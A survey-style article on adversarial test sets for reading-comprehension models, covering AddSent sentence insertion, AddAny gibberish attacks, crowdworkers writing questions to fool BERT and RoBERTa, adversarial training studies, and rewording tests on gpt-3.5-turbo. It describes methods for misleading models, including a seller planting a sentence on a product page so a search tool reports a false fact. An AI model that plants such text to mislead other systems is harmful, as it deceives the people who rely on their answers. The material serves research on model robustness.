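| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |
| BiDAF ensemble | 80.0 | 34.2 | 46.9 |
| Average of 16 models | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 |

Human performance drops 13 points on AddSent mostly because each question is scored by the worst of several attempts. A reader who errs on 5% of questions for reasons unrelated to the added sentence has about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of erring at least once in five independent attempts. A model of this kind always gives the same answer to the same text, so it makes no such random errors. When people answered the original correctly but the AddSent version incorrectly, they took their answer from the added sentence in only 27.3% of cases, compared with 96.6% for the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely.

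AddOneSent is therefore the fairer comparison. People lose 3.4 points on it and the 16 models lose 28.8 on average.

Training on altered paragraphs helped much less when the alterations changed. Jia and Liang added a misleading sentence of this kind to the end of every SQuAD training paragraph, without the crowdworkers' corrections, and BiDAF's score on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the sentence to the start of the test paragraphs and changed the fake answers, for example from Jeff Dean to Charles Babbage. The retrained model scored 39.2, against 34.3 for one with ordinary training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the fake answers used in training. Training with small disturbances to the word vectors did not solve the problem either. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) found that a BERT model trained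 this way had the best AddSent score in its comparison mainly because it was better at ordinary questions.

### The leaderboard models on AddSent

Miller and colleagues ran 93 of their leaderboard models on both versions. On average, the models lost about 35 F1 points on AddSent and 26 on AddOneSent, more than on any of the four SQuAD-Shifts sets. Scores again rose with SQuAD scores, with slopes of 1.51 for AddSent and 1.48 for AddOneSent, but the models lay much farther from the fitted line. R² was 0.73 for AddSent and 0.79 for AddOneSent, compared with 0.89 for Amazon reviews, the loosest fit among the four new sets. Using the probit scale raised R² to 0.82 for AddSent, still well below the 0.94 for Amazon.

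R² understates the difference, because a steeper line spreads the scores out and makes the same errors look smaller. If the SQuAD scores have a standard deviation s and the line has slope b, the typical distance of a model from the line is

$$b\,s\,\sqrt{\frac{1-R^2}{R^2}}$$

The SQuAD scores of these 93 models have a standard deviation of about 7.1. That gives a typical distance of 6.5 points on AddSent, and about 3.4 on Amazon if the spread is the same there. A SQuAD score therefore predicts a model's AddSent score roughly half as precisely as it predicts the model's Amazon score.

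The smaller number of questions doesn't explain the scatter. Several old models, such as Ruminating Reader, have exactly the same scores in both studies, so Miller and colleagues presumably used the same 1,000 questions. Because F1 on each question is between 0 and 100, the standard error of an average over 1,000 questions cannot exceed 1.6 points.

Some of the scatter arises because three of the models had trained on SQuAD's development set, from which AddSent takes its questions. One of them, XLNet-123++, ranks first on both AddSent and AddOneSent, and a version of Common-sense Governed BERT-123 rises from 23rd on SQuAD to 7th on AddSent. Even with that training, XLNet-123++ scored only 77.2 on AddSent.

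Most of the reordering involves models with no such advantage. By F1, the single-model version of Smarnet rises 38 places on AddSent, from 72nd to 34th, while an EAZI ensemble falls 28 places and a MEMEN ensemble falls 23. These moves reflect large differences in score, since EAZI is 6.7 points ahead of Smarnet on SQuAD and 8.2 points behind it on AddSent.

The next table shows how many places each model moves up or down from its SQuAD rank, with ranks based on exact match. The number of models ranked varies by column, from 93 to 112.

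| Model | AddSent | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smarnet (single) | +38 | −6 | −10 | −7 |
| Conductor-net (single) | +35 | +3 | −6 | −6 |
| Mnemonic Reader (single) | +24 | +1 | −4 | −8 |
| MARS (single) | −5 | −16 | −19 | −31 |
| EAZI (ensemble) | −23 | +4 | −1 | +2 |
| MEMEN (ensemble) | −24 | −4 | −2 | −6 |

The three models here that gain most on AddSent all fall on Reddit and Amazon. EAZI's ensemble is among the easiest to mislead with an added sentence, yet it keeps its place on all three kinds of new text. MARS nearly holds its rank on AddSent but drops 31 places on Amazon reviews.

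Jia and Liang noticed in 2017 that the Mnemonic Reader models were strong. They guessed that a layer connecting distant parts of the paragraph helps the model combine all the evidence for the correct answer, so that it ranks that answer above the fake one. If they are right, the advantage would not carry over to a review that never names its product, because the rest of the review contains no extra evidence for the layer to connect.

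The XLNet models also switch order. XLNet beats XLNet-123 on AddOneSent (83.5 to 78.4) but loses to it on Amazon reviews (81.7 to 85.7). This pair is not ideal because XLNet is an outlier that often seems to get the start or end of an answer wrong on new text. But BERT+WWM+MT shows the same reversal against XLNet-123. Its exact match score is lower on SQuAD (88.7 to 89.6), higher on AddSent (69.4 to 63.7) and lower on Amazon (65.5 to 72.2).

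The added sentence misled the BiDAF ensemble less often when the question was short. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of those the ensemble still answered correctly, compared with 11.8% of those on which it was misled. The program always changes at least one word of the question, and in a short question that can remove most of the overlap with the misleading sentence. In SQuAD-Shifts, by contrast, the sets with the shortest questions have the largest drops.

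### Questions written to fool a model

AddSent alters existing examples by a fixed recipe, but people can also search for a model's weaknesses themselves. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) used this approach to build AdversarialQA, a dataset of 36,000 questions on SQuAD passages. A crowdworker reads a passage, writes a question and highlights the answer, and a model immediately answers the same question. If the overlap between the two answers exceeds an F1 of 40, the model's answer counts as correct and the worker tries again. Only questions the model fails to answer correctly enter the dataset.

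Bartolo and colleagues repeated the procedure with three models of increasing strength, all fine-tuned on SQuAD: BiDAF, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large. For each model, they collected 10,000 training, 1,000 validation and 1,000 test questions. Workers beat BiDAF with 59.4% of their questions, BERT with 47.1% and RoBERTa with 44.0%.

A worker can also seem to beat a model by asking an unanswerable question or marking the wrong answer. Bartolo and colleagues therefore had three other people answer each validation and test question, and kept a question only if at least one of them matched the original answer. Between 82.6% and 88.0% of the questions passed, depending on the model, with the lowest share among those written against RoBERTa.

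The human scores measure how closely the answer of one randomly chosen validator matches the original answer. The table shows F1 scores on the test questions for humans and for fresh copies of the models trained on the full SQuAD training set.

| | SQuAD | BiDAF set | BERT set | RoBERTa set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.1 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| BERT | 86.9 | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| RoBERTa | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
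| People | not measured | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

Every question here has only one reference answer, which lowers all the scores, including those on SQuAD. The human scores of 74 to 79 are therefore not comparable to the 92 that practiced readers scored on Amazon reviews. Removing questions whose answers no validator could match raises the human scores. The questions still became harder for people as the target model got stronger, with human scores falling about five points from the first set to the last.

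BERT and RoBERTa score almost the same on SQuAD, but RoBERTa leads by 7.6 points on questions written to fool BERT and trails by 2.2 points on questions written to fool RoBERTa. A choice between the two models based on either set would therefore depend partly on which one the workers were trying to fool.

The effect even depends on the individual trained copy of a network. The copies that the workers faced score 0 exact match by construction, and 5 to 6 F1. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained the same networks on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples, the new copies scored between 21 and 29 F1. Some of the weaknesses the workers found were therefore accidents of one training run, but most were not, since the new copies still scored far below people.

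The adversarial questions also use more paraphrase and outside knowledge than SQuAD's, and more of them require combining facts. In samples of 100, the passage states the answer nearly word for word for 57% of SQuAD questions, but for only 8% of those written against BiDAF.

### A randomized test of adversarial training questions

If adversarial questions expose what models can't do, training on them might produce better reading models in general. Bartolo and colleagues found encouraging results with questions written against the weakest model they targeted. RoBERTa trained on 10,000 of these questions scored 80.0 on SQuAD, only 2.8 points less than after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions. On a compatible part of Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, it scored 66.9, compared with 62.8 after training on SQuAD. Training on questions written against RoBERTa itself gave lower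 scores, 72.1 on SQuAD and 61.6 on Natural Questions.

The SQuAD questions in that comparison came from different workers, four years earlier, under different conditions. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) removed these differences by randomly assigning workers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, a similar pretrained model, and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model involved. All three saw the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and wrote five questions per passage for the same base pay of $0.75. Workers in the first two groups earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model, so their pay doubled if all five did.

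For the BERT part of the experiment, Kaushik and colleagues took the passages on which at least one question had fooled the model and built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. The first contains questions that fooled BERT, the second a random sample of all the attempts, successful or not, and the third ordinary questions. Each set has the same number of questions about each passage, so the sets don't differ in passages or size. Fine-tuning RoBERTa ten times on each set gave these average F1 scores.

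| Test set | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on random attempts to fool BERT | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA, BiDAF set | 61.9 | 63.4 | 55.0 |
| AdversarialQA, BERT set | 42.5 | 43.6 | 32.1 |
| AdversarialQA, RoBERTa set | 32.2 | 31.6 | 23.4 |
| SQuAD | 77.6 | 81.4 | 82.2 |
| NewsQA | 50.7 | 56.1 | 61.9 |
| DROP | 46.8 | 51.2 | 38.9 |
| Average of 12 MRQA datasets | 51.0 | 55.6 | 57.5 |

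Training RoBERTa on adversarial questions improved its scores on other adversarial questions but lowered them on nearly all the other datasets. On 11 of the 12 MRQA datasets, it did better after training on ordinary questions than after training on successful attacks. The exception was DROP, whose creators had also collected questions with a model in the loop. BERT, the model the workers had attacked, gained little even on AdversarialQA. On the RoBERTa set, it scored 21.0 after training on successful attacks and 20.4 after training on ordinary questions. On the BiDAF set, training on successful attacks left it 4.7 points worse than training on ordinary questions.

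Randomly chosen attempts were better training data than those that succeeded in fooling the model. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model changes the questions more than success does. The successful attempts may also have contained more mistakes, since a question with a wrongly marked answer will usually "fool" a good model. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, so some faulty ones probably remained. The study does not report a human F1, which would have helped to show how many.

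The bonus also changed what people asked about. Among the 1,130 ordinary questions in the validation set, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who". Among the successful attacks, the numbers were 50 and 159. BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, and workers who noticed this switched to other kinds of questions, such as those requiring arithmetic on numbers in the passage.

The two studies conflict less than their summaries suggest. Both found that training on questions written against a strong model lowers RoBERTa's SQuAD score, by 7.7 points in Bartolo and colleagues' experiment with questions written against BERT and by 4.6 in Kaushik and colleagues'. The first study tested on two ordinary datasets and the second on far more, where the losses were easier to see. Mixing in ordinary questions helped in both. When Kaushik and colleagues added their original 23,100 training questions,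 the average gap between training on random attempts and training on ordinary questions shrank from 1.9 points to 1.1, although training on successful attacks still trailed by 5.6. Neither study tested on SQuAD-Shifts, so the effect on Reddit posts and Amazon reviews is unknown.

### The dispute over adversarial evaluation

Supporters of adversarial test sets argue that ordinary ones are too easy. A model can score well on SQuAD by finding the sentence that shares the most words with the question and picking a phrase of the right type from it. The sentences that Jia and Liang add to the passages separate such a model from one that rejects sentences that resemble the question but are about something else. A natural test set could do the same only if it happened to contain enough misleading sentences.

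Ordinary text does contain some distracting sentences, such as the one about a football lineup in the Kennedy passage, so AddSent isolates and exaggerates a real difficulty. The exaggeration is large, though. Štefánik and colleagues found that on unaltered SQuAD questions, RoBERTa-Large lost only about 3% of its accuracy where a shortcut failed. RoBERTa is newer than the 16 models that Jia and Liang tested, so part of the difference comes from better models.

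Adversarially built test sets also leave more room for improvement. RoBERTa scored 93.6 F1 on SQuAD's development set, but on the questions written against it, a fresh copy is 47 points behind people. Bartolo and colleagues expect the method to be most useful on mature datasets like SQuAD. Such a gap helps researchers choose what to work on, but its size means little. If workers keep trying until they fool the target model, its exact match on the resulting questions is zero whether it fails on half of all questions or on one in a thousand. The share of attempts that succeed is more informative, and its fall from 59.4% for BiDAF to 44.0% for RoBERTa is arguably the best measure of progress in that study.

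Models can also come close to human scores on adversarial test sets. RoBERTa trained on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets scores 74.1 on the BiDAF set, within five points of the human score. On AddSent, XLNet reached 76.5, three points below the crowdworkers, when the best leaderboard model on Amazon reviews was still more than six points below the practiced readers. The human scores come from different procedures, so the two gaps are only roughly comparable, but they show that an adversarial test doesn't always stay difficult for longer than a natural one.

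A more serious objection is that the results depend on which model the test set was built against. This dependence is extreme in AddAny, Jia and Liang's most aggressive attack, which appends ten words of gibberish and keeps swapping words until the model's answer is as bad as possible. Gibberish tuned to the BiDAF ensemble reduces that ensemble's F1 to 2.7, but gibberish tuned to a Match-LSTM model leaves it at 60.9. AddSent's grammatical sentences transfer between models much better. Those chosen against the same Match-LSTM model reduce the BiDAF ensemble's F1 to 39.1, close to the 34.2 it scores on sentences chosen against it.

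One reply is that a test set can be built without querying the model at all, as AddOneSent was. This helps only a little, since AddOneSent's R² of 0.79 is still well below those for the natural sets, so most of the reordering must come from the misleading sentences themselves rather than from choosing the worst one for each model. The other reply, from Bartolo and colleagues, is that questions written against a weak model remain useful for training. RoBERTa scored 39.9 on the RoBERTa set after training on questions written against BiDAF, close to the 41.0 it scored after training on questions written against RoBERTa. They also suggest having workers write questions against several models at once, so that the selection of questions doesn't depend on one model's quirks.

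The remaining objection is that adversarial test sets don't reflect how people use question-answering systems, which seems right for most users. Shoppers don't write questions to defeat a search tool, and reviewers don't add a sentence about an imaginary product that resembles the real one. The rankings support this, since a shop that picked the model most resistant to added sentences could easily end up with one that is worse at reading reviews. But adversarial tests are useful where someone gains from a false answer. A seller could plant a sentence in a product page so that a search tool reports the wrong fact. The shop would then need to know the model's worst-case performance, which a random sample of honest reviews cannot show.

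### Language models and reworded questions

Later tests of language models have mostly altered the question or made natural changes to the passage. In *MultiQ&A*, Cho and Watson (2025) used gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, both to reword questions and to answer them. They prompted the model for several radically different wordings of each question. The model then answered the original and each rewording in separate calls, without access to its other answers. This produced 1.9 million reworded questions across 12 datasets, including versions of more than 77,000 answerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, which the model answered given the passage.

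Cho and Watson measure worst-case robustness, the share of questions that the model gets right in every wording, and best-case robustness, the share it gets right in at least one. They also combine the answers by voting and conclude that the combined answers stay fairly robust and consistent.

The worst-case score works like AddSent but takes the minimum over wordings instead of added sentences. It has the same flaw that lowered the human score there. Cho and Watson ran the model at a high temperature, which makes its answers vary at random. If such a model were right 90% of the time on each of six wordings, with independent errors, it would be right on all six only 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of the time, even if the wording made no difference. Asking the identical question six times would show how much of the loss is due to chance.

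The rewordings also lack the human check that AddSent had. One of Cho and Watson's published samples starts from a question about what breaks down decaying plants in moist forests. A rewording changes this to what type of forest such organisms live in. That question has a different answer, so a model that answered it correctly would be marked wrong.

Since gpt-3.5-turbo is several generations old, these results provide little evidence of how the leading models of late 2026 would do on adversarial test sets. Wu and colleagues' tests on later Wikipedia edits don't provide that evidence, because nobody designed those edits to mislead a model. Running a current model on the original AddSent would not provide much either, because Jia and Liang released their altered paragraphs and the model may have trained on them.

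The method is easy to reuse. Researchers could write new questions about recent posts and reviews, measure a model's F1, then append a misleading sentence to each passage and measure again. Repeating this with new Wikipedia passages would show whether the misleading sentences lower F1 more on unfamiliar text.
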